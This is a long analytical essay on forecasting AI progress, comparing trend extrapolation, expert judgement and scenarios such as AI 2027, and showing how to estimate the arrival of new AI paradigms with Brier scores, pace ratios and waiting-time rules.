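### Recognising the end of a trend

Training computation and benchmark scores both began rising faster than before, so people who extended the earlier trends expected too little. Computation per dollar kept to roughly the same trend through both changes. The histories of particle accelerators and travel speed show that long trends can also slow or stop, even after continuing through several changes of design.

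A stop in AI progress would take months to detect. Claude Fable 5's score has a 90% interval of about 3 points either way, so the difference between two such scores is uncertain by about 4.5 points if their errors are independent. With a trend of 14 points a year, a complete stop would take at least four months to produce a shortfall that large, and a return to 6 points a year would take nearly seven. Detection would take longer in practice because new models are released irregularly.

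A test with too few tasks that are still hard for models can hide a change in the trend in either direction, as Understanding AI pointed out when Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest problems. Public scores could also level off if companies kept their best models private.

The evidence would be much stronger if models at several companies, including unreleased ones, showed no improvement for a year or more on tests with many unsolved tasks, while training computation kept growing at its usual rate. If computation also stopped growing, the cause might be a shortage of money or electricity, and progress could resume when the shortage ended.

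Even if results stayed flat while computation grew at a constant rate, that might mean only that LLMs had reached their limit. To conclude that the whole field had stopped, a forecaster would also want to see large trials of other designs fail, or developers give up on them. For travel speed, such a sign came in 1973, when the United States cancelled its nuclear rocket programme after years of successful engine tests, because this showed that nobody was going to pay for a faster design even though one was still possible.

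## Which methods have forecast better

Trend lines, expert judgement and scenarios have all been wrong about AI, so they should be compared by how wrong each has been. A fair test applies every method to the same question, on the same day, about the same future date, but few forecasters have worked under those conditions. Choosing a score also takes care, because a trend line gives a number for every date, while a scenario gives one sequence of events, often without probabilities.

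### Scoring a curve and a story

When forecasters state probabilities, researchers usually compare them by the Brier score:

B = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here n is the number of questions, pᵢ is the probability a forecaster gave to event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Suppose one forecaster gives AI an 80% chance of passing one test this year and a 60% chance of passing another, while a second forecaster says 50% and 10%. AI passes the first test and fails the second. The first forecaster scores (0.04 + 0.36)/2 = 0.20 and the second scores (0.25 + 0.01)/2 = 0.13, so the second did better overall despite giving a lower probability to the test AI passed.

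If the true chance of an event is q and a forecaster states p, the expected score is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first part is zero when p equals q, so forecasters do best by stating what they believe. The second part depends only on the question. A perfect forecaster of coin tosses still scores 0.25, while almost anybody can score close to zero on whether the world's population will exceed five billion. Muehlhauser (2019) therefore warns, in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, against comparing the scores of people who forecast different things.

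A scenario without probabilities can be scored by its pace ratio, which is the predicted time for a certain amount of progress divided by the actual time. If the scenario predicts 6 months and the progress takes 8, the ratio is 6/8, or 0.75. Trend lines can be scored the same way, so the ratio is useful for comparing the two, but forecasters who admit uncertainty score no better for it.

Some planners would object to both measures. The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) argues that a forecast succeeds if it leads to better decisions, whether or not it is accurate. That standard is reasonable for a planning exercise, but it is even harder to apply, because nobody can see what people would have decided without the forecast.

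AI forecasts have a further problem, which is that the answers tend to move together. If models improve faster than expected, they will probably beat the forecasts in mathematics, programming and revenue all at once. When the errors on n questions have an average correlation of ρ, the questions carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Ten questions with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.8 independent questions, and a thousand of them would still be worth only 2. A forecaster who beats everyone on ten AI benchmarks may therefore have been right about one thing.

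### What older technology forecasts show

The largest reviews of past forecasts come from a group of analysts working for the US Department of Defense. Their first review covered 310 forecasts that they could check. Carie Mullins then led a larger study in 2012, described in New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). Her team took 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents, judged 2,092 specific enough to assess, and found enough evidence to determine whether 1,055 of those came true.

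Forecasts based on numerical trends were more accurate than those based on opinion, and short-term forecasts were more accurate than long-term ones. Six of the eight kinds of method did better than a random guess. But the team could not build a model that predicted which forecasts would succeed, so success depended heavily on luck or on factors they had not recorded.

The journal article from this work, *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau, Mullins and colleagues, 2013), tested nine features of a forecast and found that only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Quantitative methods were best at predicting when something would happen. Events predicted by experts were the most likely to happen at all, whether or not the date was right. This is plausible, since a specialist may know that a problem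 is solvable without knowing when anyone will fund the work.

Under their rule, a forecast succeeded if it missed the event's date by no more than 30% of the forecast's time horizon. For example, a forecast made in 2000 for 2010 would succeed if the event happened between 2007 and 2013. Of forecasts of up to ten years, 38–39% succeeded, compared with only 14% of longer ones, even though the rule allowed longer forecasts more years of error.

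A second review, *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018), looks far more encouraging. Kott and Perconti collected 81 forecasts from the 1990s about military technology in 2020. Ten senior US Army scientists rated the forecasts they each felt qualified to judge, on a scale from 0 (not true) to 1 (entirely true). The average rating was 0.76.

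Most of the difference between 14% and 76% could come from how success was defined. Kott and Perconti asked whether a technology existed by 2020 anywhere in the world, at least as a fully tested system. They would count a device that appeared in 2003 as a success, even if it failed the 30% rule by arriving too early. They also gave partial credit and removed caveats from the original forecasts, so that "possible if research goes well" became "will be available".

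The reviews agree more on which subjects have been forecast well. Kott and Perconti found an average accuracy score of 0.87 for technologies that gather and process information and 0.65 for weapons, vehicles and armour. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) reviewed 100 innovations that Herman Kahn, the pioneer of scenarios, and Anthony Wiener had called very likely in 1967. Fewer than half had arrived by 2000, but about 80% of those in computers and communications had. Albright attributed this to trends in those fields that were already clear in 1967.

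Trend forecasts may have come out ahead because they tackled easier questions. People extrapolate trends where they have a long run of data, which is also where progress has been steady, and they ask experts about inventions that don't exist yet. Muehlhauser similarly complains that most reviews of past forecasts lack a simple baseline, such as a poll or a straight-line extrapolation, to show how hard the questions were. He did not find the "random guess" in the Defense Department reviews a convincing substitute.

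Open Philanthropy paid for another attempt, Mullins (2018), which set out to check at least 400 long-range forecasts. The study treated each forecast as a claim that an event would first happen in about a certain year, which can give odd results. For example, one forecast from 1972 was that the air would contain 380 parts per million of carbon dioxide by 2000. It reached that level in about 2005, so the forecast was wrong as stated, but five years is a small error on a 28-year horizon. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* advises against drawing any major conclusions from the study.

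There is much less evidence on how well scenarios forecast. Kott and Perconti mention a study of 18 scenarios about mental health care, written in 1981. Forecasters had expected nine to come true and nine not to, and thirty years later 13 of those 18 predictions were right. Someone tossing a coin would do that well about one time in twenty, so the result is mildly encouraging. Twelve of the forecasts in Kott and Perconti's own collection came from a novel, Ralph Peters's *The War in 2020*, and they call some of its technology uncannily accurate. But they chose not to compare their sources, partly because a novelist's main aim is to tell a story.

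### Eighteen months of AI forecasts

In October, Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, reviewed recent AI forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). He included his own forecasts, some of which he had made for the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The panel puts the same questions to AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events.

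| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, higher than most) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score (hard programming problems), end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, well above every group's average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters), 6 hours (Todd) | Passed 3 hours in April 2026 |
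| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Todd considers the leaders of AI companies only a little too optimistic, since what they expected in six months usually took six to 18 months (a pace ratio of 0.33 to 1). If their longer forecasts were off by the same proportion, something they expected in five years could take 15.

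The superforecasters' result is surprising given their record elsewhere. According to Open Philanthropy, superforecasters in Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project were about as accurate a year before a question closed as four months before. Most of those questions concerned politics and economics, where forecasters are often right to assume that little will change. That assumption would have misled anyone forecasting AI in 2025.

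The largest error by far concerned mathematics. In December 2024, a survey asked over 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences when AI would solve an unsolved problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. Their median answer was about 2054. AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026 and, with a mathematician's guidance, the Riemann hypothesis in November. The first proof took 21 months rather than the median forecast of 29 years, a pace ratio of about 17.

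Todd did little better. He gave a 7% chance of such a proof by the end of 2027, so his Brier score is 0.86. He had expected a larger gap between solving problems with known answers and making original discoveries. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict the progress. Gary Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

### Todd's two mistakes

When Todd made his early forecasts, it was unclear whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last. He often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, for example, the old trend was 6 points a year and the new one 14, so a halfway forecast would have been 10. If the new trend continued, that forecast would be 6 points too low after 18 months, or about five months behind.

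It is debatable whether this was a mistake. If the two trends were equally likely, the midpoint was the single number with the smallest expected squared error. But progress was likely to follow one trend or the other, so the midpoint was an unlikely result. A range covering both trends would have described the situation better.

Todd's other mistake was to treat a rise in a benchmark score from 2% to 4% as equal to a rise from 10% to 12%. He had not fully appreciated that when scores follow a log curve, going from 2% to 4% is as large a step as going from 10% to 20%. Closer to 100%, equal steps are equal changes in log-odds instead.

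Forecasts for FrontierMath depend on whether one extends the trend in percentage points or in odds. The best score rose from 2% in late 2024 to 40.7% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. Adding the same number of percentage points again would give 79% at the end of 2026, while multiplying the odds by the same factor again, about 34, would give 96%. Models had reached 94% by September 2026.

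The apparent success of log-odds depends heavily on where the trend starts. OpenAI's o3 model, announced in December 2024, raised the best score from 2% to 24%. A forecaster who started the trend at 24% would multiply the odds by only 2.2 and predict 60% for the end of 2026. The two starting points are weeks apart, and the forecaster has to choose between them before calculating anything.

Not all forecasters underestimated progress. In Epoch AI's survey, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, which was almost exactly right. The median forecasts were too low for Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark (62% against an actual 82%), and for computer use (60% against 72.6%), but too high for SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark (88% against 81%). Oddly, many LEAP forecasters later expected a lower FrontierMath score for the end of 2026 than Epoch AI's respondents had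 expected for the end of 2025.

An analysis of an earlier tournament for Open Philanthropy also found that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computation, research publications and, to a lesser extent, economic measures. Todd's forecasts show a similar contrast. His two clear misses were benchmark scores that he forecast much too low, while his median forecast of $225 billion for revenue at the end of 2026 may prove too high.

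### Grading AI 2027

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, compared its numerical predictions for 2025 with what happened. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, they concluded in February that progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace. They thought most of the predictions without numbers were on pace.

The figure of 65% depends on how Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged. They grouped the predictions into categories, such as benchmarks and revenue, and averaged over the categories, which gave 58–66% depending on the details. Averaging over the individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The two methods can give different results when some categories contain many more predictions than others. If one category has six predictions with a ratio of 1.0 and another has a single prediction at 0.2, the average is 0.89 over predictions but 0.6 over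 categories. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred to average over categories, which made the forecast look less accurate. In July they raised their estimate to about 75% after a preliminary look at newer data.

Individual results varied widely:

- **Programming benchmark:** The scenario had SWE-bench Verified rising from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025. The best model reached 74.5%.
- **Revenue:** OpenAI's yearly rate was about $20 billion at the end of 2025, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. By September 2026 the scenario's leading company was earning $38 billion a year, but Anthropic was earning around $65 billion, according to Todd.
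- **Company value:** OpenAI was worth $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than the leading companies in the story.
- **AI's help with research:** This was behind the predicted pace, mainly because the authors now think AI was helping less at the start of 2025 than they had believed.

For time horizons, the forecast's accuracy depends on which curve counts as the forecast. The published graph contained an error, and actual progress was 0.66 times as fast as the graph showed. It was 1.04 times as fast as the curve the model should have produced. The graph therefore makes the forecast look much too fast, although the underlying model was almost exactly right.

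A pace ratio can also correct the story's later dates. *AI 2027* came out in April 2025 and placed the step from automated coding to superintelligence between the start and end of 2027, roughly 21 to 32 months after publication. Lifland and Kokotajlo divided those intervals by 0.65 and got late 2027 to mid-2029. Dividing by 0.75 gives about August 2027 to the end of 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo also applied the correction using their newer model, which assumes slower growth in computation and staff, and got mid-2028 to mid-2030.

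At the time, Kokotajlo expected full automation of coding in 2029 and Lifland expected it in the early 2030s, both later than the simple correction implied. In November they moved to 2027 for an even harder milestone. If the new date is right, dividing the story's dates by a single number will have forecast better than their much more elaborate model.

The grades for AI 2027's predictions are not yet strong evidence for writing scenarios as a forecasting method. AI 2027 mostly extends existing trends through the end of 2026, so the grades so far largely test the extrapolation of well-chosen trends. The part that only a scenario could supply, in which AI transforms AI research and companies adopt new designs, is set in 2027.

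### Benchmarks against real work

All these grades assume that the measures are valid. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam extends his objection about time-horizon trends to *AI 2027*. He finds that the scenario overstates the length of real tasks that AI can complete at an 80% success rate by a factor of more than 100, compared with 33 to 41 for extrapolations of METR's trend.

OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check. Between March and October 2026, its agents' success rate doubled to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and rose from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Using the geometric midpoints of these ranges, 2.8 and 5.7 hours, we can fit a curve like METR's to the two rates for each month and read off the time horizons.

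| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% time horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% time horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The 80% figures are less reliable because they extend the curve to tasks much shorter than two hours, but the October figure matches the 16 minutes that Naam reports after his own adjustments. His claim that performance on real work is falling further behind the benchmark holds up well at 80%. At 50%, however, the horizon doubled every five months, only a little slower than the four months METR has measured on its own tasks. Agents' ability to do longer jobs therefore improved about as fast as the benchmark implied, while their reliability on short jobs hardly improved.

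One reason could be that agents fail some jobs however short they are, because the instructions are unclear or a tool is broken. If 15% of jobs are like this, an agent has to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, and even a large improvement in its abilities will barely lengthen the 80% horizon. Naam's adjustment allows for such failures, though it is hard to know how many there are.

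Part of the gap also arises because METR times people who are new to a project. Naam accepts that a specialist who knows the work might be up to ten times as fast. Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* that even if their measurements were off by a factor of 10, in under a decade AI would do many tasks that take people days or weeks. At their original rate of one doubling every seven months, a tenfold error delays a forecast date by 23 months. A gap of 33 or 41 times is larger than the tenfold error they allowed for.

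OpenAI's figures also have weaknesses. For its first report, in September, the company used an AI classifier to decide which tasks had succeeded, and left out those with an uncertain outcome. OpenAI says more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure, so a shift towards communication tasks, such as writing reports, would raise the average even if the models had not improved.

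A success rate can also understate how useful an agent is, because a researcher can discard a failed attempt and try again. In one internal survey, 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers preferred the newest model to a mid-career engineer using a 2024 model, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026).

The same records show that a company's promises are hard to score. In 2025 OpenAI set a goal of having an "automated research intern" by September 2026, and it announced that month that it had succeeded. It defined the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A month later its agents were completing only 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks on their own. That result is compatible with the announcement because the definition included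 no minimum success rate. Whether the forecast counts as correct therefore depends on how reliable a judge requires the system to be.

Naam has a good case against reading a time horizon as the length of job that one can safely hand to an AI, but a weaker one against using the trend to forecast time horizons themselves. *AI 2027* used the same kind of task as METR, and its authors had warned that AI could do much less well on real work.

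### Separating the method from the forecaster

The best-supported conclusion is that, for quantities people have measured for years, extending the trend by a year or two has usually predicted dates better than opinion has. The Defense Department reviews found this across many technologies, and the recent AI results mostly agree. The researchers who predicted a Millennium Prize proof in 2054 were relying on judgement about something with no obvious trend, and their forecast was far off.

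Extending trends alone has not worked well over longer periods. Cotra's brain-based calculation also extended trends, and it was wrong mainly because one of them, algorithmic progress, was much faster than she had assumed. Most of the AI forecasts scored so far looked less than two years ahead, so they provide little evidence of how well forecasts for 2035 will do.

Much of the recent ranking could also be luck, because it depends heavily on whether the faster progress of 2024 continued. If the Capabilities Index had gone back to 6 points a year, the superforecasters would probably now look accurate and *AI 2027* exaggerated. Many forecasts missed in the same direction, which supports this reading. Fye and colleagues found that forecasts about older technologies were as likely to be too late as too early.

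A method's record is also hard to separate from the skill of the person using it. Kokotajlo wrote a scenario in 2021 that anticipated much of what happened, and later helped write *AI 2027*. Writing scenarios may have helped him forecast well, but he might have done equally well with a quantitative model.

*Crowd performance analysis*, from a small project at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), came closer to a proper test. It compared a crowd's forecasts with projections of past trends on 16 questions, to see whether the crowd could tell when a trend was about to break. The early results suggested that it might. Sixteen questions are too few to be sure, but if the result holds up, the best method may be to start from the trend and let people argue for departures from it.

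A decisive comparison would assign forecasters at random to different methods and give them all the same information. One group would extend trends, another would estimate what each task requires, a third would write scenarios before giving probabilities, and a fourth would simply give its opinions. A mechanical extrapolation would be the baseline. Everyone would answer the same precisely worded questions, including some about real work and about which designs companies will use.

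The test would need many questions. If two methods differ by 0.02 in their average Brier scores, and the difference varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 0.2, it would take (2 × 0.2/0.02)², or 400, independent questions for the gap to equal two standard errors. Questions about AI alone cannot provide that many in a single year because their answers are so closely related, so the organisers would need to include other technologies and repeat the exercise for several years.

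They should also keep a list of important developments that no group predicted. Kott and Perconti consider the lack of such a count a serious limitation of their own study and most others. The list is especially important for AI, because a forecaster's score doesn't fall when a new design appears that the forecaster was never asked about.

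## How to allow for unknown fixes and designs in a forecast

A forecaster can estimate how likely a new design is to arrive in time to matter, even though nobody can describe it yet. The estimate depends on what job the AI has to do, how likely current designs are to manage it, how long a new paradigm would take to arrive if they can't, and how long it would then take to mature.

### The job and two routes to it

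The forecast should be about whether AI can do a particular job, without specifying how the AI works. For example, it could say that by the end of 2031, some AI will be able to learn an unfamiliar office job in a month as well as a competent new employee. *Broad Timelines*, by the philosopher Toby Ord, reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel uses a similar standard, with a median date of 2032. LLMs do not keep learning while they work, so a successor to them might matter a lot for this job.

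Let s be the chance that LLMs can do the job at all, counting any fixes that keep most of the design. Let p be the chance that they do it by the deadline if they can, and q the chance that a new paradigm does it by then if they can't. The forecast is

s × p + (1 − s) × q

The value of p should come from what LLMs have achieved without a change of paradigm. METR's trend in time horizons since 2019 includes the arrival of reasoning models, and estimates of algorithmic progress since 2012 include the gains from the transformer. A forecaster who extends either trend and then adds extra progress for new paradigms counts some of that progress twice.

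### The waiting-time rule

The wait for a new paradigm is the hardest part to estimate. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander estimates it using Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that things tend to last about as long again as they already have. The mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot named the rule after an anecdote about comedians' careers (Ord, 2023, *The Lindy Effect*).

One way to derive the rule is to suppose that new paradigms arrive at a constant rate of λ a year, but nobody knows λ. The chance that none arrives in a years is e^(−λa). A forecaster who began by treating every value of λ as equally likely should therefore, after a years without a new paradigm, weight each value by e^(−λa). High rates now look less plausible. Averaging over all values of λ from zero upwards gives the chance that the current paradigm lasts at least t more years:

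∫e^(−λ(a+t))dλ / ∫e^(−λa)dλ = (1/(a + t)) / (1/a) = a/(a + t)

This equals one half when t = a, so the median wait for a successor is the paradigm's present age. The chance of a successor is 25% by t = a/3 and 75% by t = 3a.

| Last change of this size | Age in 2026 | 25% chance of a successor | 50% chance | 75% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (2017) | 9 years | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
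| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 years | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |

Alexander uses the 25% and 50% figures to support his view that AGI could be close even if it needs a new paradigm. But the rule also gives a 25% chance that no advance as large as the transformer will arrive in the next 27 years. The average wait under the rule is infinite, because the probability of longer waits falls too slowly for the average to be finite.

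As Ord points out, the expected wait can grow longer without the thing itself becoming more durable. In this derivation, the transformer is as easy to replace in its ninth year as in its first, and the expected wait grows only because the forecaster has learned that replacements are probably rare.

### When the rule misleads

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott made a similar rule famous in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993). He argued that if you come across something at a random moment in its existence, there is an even chance that you are in the first half. The physicist Carlton Caves replied in *Predicting future duration from present age* (2008) that this holds only while you don't know the thing's age. Once you do, you should also use whatever you know about how long such things last. In 1999 Caves found six dogs more than ten years old and offered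 to bet Gott $1,000 on each that it would not live to twice its age, though Gott's rule gave each dog an even chance of doing so. Gott declined, and Caves would have won all six bets.

Caves concluded that the rule is suitable only when a forecaster can't identify any natural time scale. AI paradigms have one, since researchers need time to develop and test a new design. A week after the transformer was published, the rule would have implied even odds of an equally important successor within another week.

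Tom Davidson had a similar problem when he applied a related method, Laplace's rule of succession, to AGI in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*. The rule treated each year since 1956 as a failed attempt and gave a 20% chance of success by 2036, but it also implied that researchers had a 50% chance of building AGI in the field's first year. Davidson replaced that 50% with 1 in 300, a judgement based on other ambitious technologies, and the chance by 2036 fell to 4%.

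The same correction works for paradigms. Suppose a forecaster would have expected, before seeing any evidence, an even chance of a successor within b years. The chance that the current paradigm lasts t more years then becomes

(a + b)/(a + b + t)

If b is five years, the chance of a successor to the transformer within three years falls from 25% to 18%.

Growth in research effort has the opposite effect, because researchers make more attempts each year. Alexander thinks that in most fields this growth roughly cancels out the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. He expects AI to progress faster than the rule predicts, because the number of researchers has grown so quickly and AI will increasingly help them.

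Davidson assumed that the number of AI researchers was growing by 11% a year. If we measure the transformer's age in researcher-years at that growth rate, the median wait for a successor falls from nine years to about four and a half. Measuring its age in computation would make the wait implausibly short. At fourfold growth a year, the total used doubles every six months, so the rule would give even odds of a new paradigm every six months. The transformer's survival from 2018 to 2026 would then have been as unlikely as winning 16 coin tosses in a row.

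### A known rate

Some forecasters may think that history tells them the rate of new paradigms. If one arrives every nine years on average, the chance of at least one within t years is

1 − e^(−t/9)

however long the current paradigm has lasted.

| Years from now | Waiting-time rule, a = 9 | Rule applied to researcher-years | Known rate of one every nine years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 38% | 28% |
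| 5 | 36% | 53% | 43% |
| 10 | 53% | 75% | 67% |
| 20 | 69% | 92% | 89% |

For a three-year forecast, the waiting-time rule with calendar years gives about the same result as a known rate. Over 20 years, the rule gives a 31% chance of no successor, while the known rate gives 11%.

Knowing the rate can help a great deal. In 1996 the Chicago White Sox had not won baseball's World Series for 79 years, and Gott's rule gave them a 10% chance of winning by 2005. Caves calculated a 26% chance by assuming that each of the 30 teams was equally likely to win each year. The White Sox won in 2005. One win doesn't show which method was better, but the number of teams was relevant, and nobody has comparable information about AI paradigms.

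Using several past events reduces the dependence on one date, but it means choosing which events to include. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, derive a formula for this. If there have been S events in the T years since the first one, counting that one, the chance of no more in the next t years is

(T/(T + t))^S

With only one event, this is the waiting-time rule. If the events are the transformer (2017), chatbots (2022) and reasoning models (2024), S is 3, T is 9, and the chance of another such change within three years is 58%. If they are the multilayer perceptron (1967), deep learning (2010) and the transformer (2017), S is still 3, but T is 59 and the chance is 14%. The second list contains larger changes, the kind that people like LeCun want, but it also covers decades when very few people worked on neural networks.

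The formula also adds an unobserved "virtual success", because without it a single event would give no usable answer. Sevilla and Erdil warn that this makes the formula overestimate the chance of early arrival when there is good reason to expect a long wait and the record is short. Their warning applies to anyone who relies on the transformer's nine years and thinks new paradigms of this size are rare, because no successor has arrived in that time.

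### A worked forecast

Suppose LLMs have a 50% chance of being able to learn an office job, and if they can, a 60% chance of doing so within five years. If they can't, assume that the wait for a new paradigm follows the rule with a = 9 and that the paradigm takes two years to mature. Byrnes and Greenblatt disagree about how fast a new paradigm would mature, and two years is only an illustration. The paradigm must therefore arrive within three years, which has a probability of 3/(9 + 3), or 25%. The forecast is

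0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 42.5%

A forecaster would say 60% if they assumed LLMs can do the job, or 30% if they accepted the 50% chance that LLMs can't but ignored possible successors.

| Change to the assumptions | Chance that a successor does the job in time (q) | Overall forecast |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 42.5% |
| Date the last paradigm to 2024 (a = 2) | 60% | 60% |
| Require a change as large as deep learning (a = 16) | 16% | 38% |
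| Measure the wait in researcher-years | 38% | 49% |
| Allow no time to mature | 36% | 48% |
| Allow four years to mature | 10% | 35% |
| Assume only half of new paradigms can do the job | 12.5% | 36% |

Counting the reasoning models of 2024 as the last new paradigm makes the largest difference to the forecast, but it is hard to justify here because they kept the transformer and still learned first by predicting text. If another change of that size would be enough, LLMs can do the job, and the fix belongs in the first half of the calculation. The value of *a* should come from the last change that was as large as the one the job requires.

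The assumption that every new paradigm succeeds is probably too generous. A world model could control robots far better than an LLM and still be no better at learning accountancy. In the table, a 50% chance that a new paradigm can do the job halves q, but the real chance could depend on why LLMs failed.

The calculation also leaves out cases where LLMs could eventually do the job but a successor does it first. There is a 20% chance that LLMs can do the job but would take longer than five years. If a new paradigm had a 25% chance of doing it in time in those cases, the forecast would rise by five points to 47.5%. Alexander's argument that laboratories won't risk money on alternatives while LLMs keep improving is a reason to add less than that. It also weakens the evidence behind the rule, because nine years may have passed without a replacement partly because few people were trying hard to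 find one.

### Using ranges for the inputs

Each input above is a single number, which makes the result look more certain than it is. Hobbhahn (2022), in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, criticized the growth rates in Cotra's model for the same reason and thought they should be distributions that could change over time.

Suppose, as in Alexander's simplified version of Cotra's calculation, that developers in 2020 still needed twelve orders of magnitude more effective compute for AGI. If effective compute grows fivefold a year, they reach that level in 2037. If annual growth of 2.5-fold, fivefold and tenfold are equally likely, the possible dates are 2050, 2037 and 2032. A forecaster who used only the middle growth rate would leave out 2032 and 2050. The late date is further from the middle one because the time required is inversely proportional to the logarithm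 of the annual growth factor.

Using a range can also change the central forecast. If 2, 9 and 16 years are equally plausible values for a, the average chance that a successor does the office job in time is 34%. The overall forecast is then 47%, compared with 42.5% using only the middle value. When more inputs are uncertain, a forecaster can have a computer draw a value for each input, repeat this thousands of times, and count how often AI does the job by the deadline. If some inputs are likely to move together, the draws should reflect that. For example, higher spending on research could shorten both the wait for a new paradigm and the time it takes to mature.

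Hobbhahn's experience shows how hard it is to choose these ranges. He adjusted Cotra's inputs and got a median date of 2036, but kept single values for the growth rates. He then used his judgement to allow for missing factors, and got a wider personal forecast with a median of 2041. By December 2023 he had moved his median to 2030 or earlier. He had also withdrawn his one argument for later dates, that hardware progress would slow down, because it didn't account for the less precise arithmetic that AI chips now use.

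A forecasting model can have the wrong structure as well as the wrong inputs. The AI Futures Project reported in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* that improving its model had changed its forecast more than new evidence had. Davidson allowed for structural error by combining several models, some based on calendar time and others on researchers or computation, and giving some initial weight to the possibility that AGI can't be built. He then gave more weight to the models that had implied a lower chance of AGI by 2020, because it hadn't arrived by then. The combined chance of AGI by 2036 was 8%, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%.

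### Earlier and later dates

A forecast can be wrong in either direction, and Cotra's was probably much too late. Yet people often treat uncertainty as a reason to expect AI later. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* calls a version of this the "Safe Uncertainty Fallacy", in which someone notices that a forecast could be wrong and concludes that nothing unusual will happen.

Allowing for successors to LLMs makes some forecasts later and others earlier. Suppose that if LLMs can learn office jobs, they have a 60% chance of succeeding in each five-year period. Someone certain that they can would expect a 90% chance of success within 13 years. The combined forecast takes about 38 years to reach 90%, because half of the cases depend on the long and uncertain wait for a new paradigm. Someone certain that LLMs can't learn these jobs, and that a successor is at least 20 years away, would expect no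 chance of success within five years, while the combined forecast gives 42.5%.

Individual forecasts often cover a much wider range of years than the dates people quote from them suggest. Ord describes Kokotajlo's forecast from earlier in 2026 for AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Its most likely year was 2028, but it gave only a 27% chance by then. The median was 2030, and the middle 80% ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord's own median for transformative AI was 2038, with an 80% range of 3 to 100 years away. He warns that a range this wide does not entitle government ministers to plan only for whichever date suits them.

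### When an unknown fix is a fair assumption

A critic could fairly object that a vague expectation that "something will turn up" can never be wrong, because any delay only means that it has not turned up yet. A forecaster can answer this objection by naming a mechanism, giving a rate from past cases, or setting a date by which the absence of a fix would count against the forecast.

A useful mechanism removes a particular limit in a way that people can test. Neuralese qualifies because researchers have built a small version and explained why it is hard to train. The claim that AI will "become more brain-like" is too vague to test unless somebody can say which part of the brain's learning they would copy and what a small experiment should show.

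Forecasters should choose their list of cases before calculating a rate from it. The difference between 58% and 14% shows how easily someone could pick the list that supports their view. The list also has to include fields, such as fusion power, where people waited decades and nothing adequate arrived.

A deadline is useful even for a fix that nobody can describe. Suppose an optimist is 80% confident that once LLMs stop improving, new paradigms will arrive about once every five years, and gives the other 20% to a rate of once every fifty years. After t years without one, the odds in favour of the faster rate are

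4 × e^(−t/5) / e^(−t/50) = 4 × e^(−0.18t)

The optimist's odds in favor of the faster rate start at 4 to 1 and fall to even after 7.7 years without a replacement for LLMs. If LLMs stopped improving at the end of 2027 and nothing had replaced them by late 2035, the optimist should think the slower rate more likely. The 7.7 years start when LLMs stop improving because laboratories have much less reason to look for a replacement before then.

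A forecaster who can't offer a mechanism, a rate or a deadline can reasonably assign a small probability to complete surprises, but no important plan should depend on it. Sceptics need to meet the same standard. At a constant rate, being 95% sure that no new paradigm will arrive in the next 20 years means expecting one about every 390 years, whereas Alexander's list has six landmark discoveries since the 1950s. To defend such a low rate, a sceptic would need to show that the remaining limits come from the task or from physics, so that a new design would not remove them.
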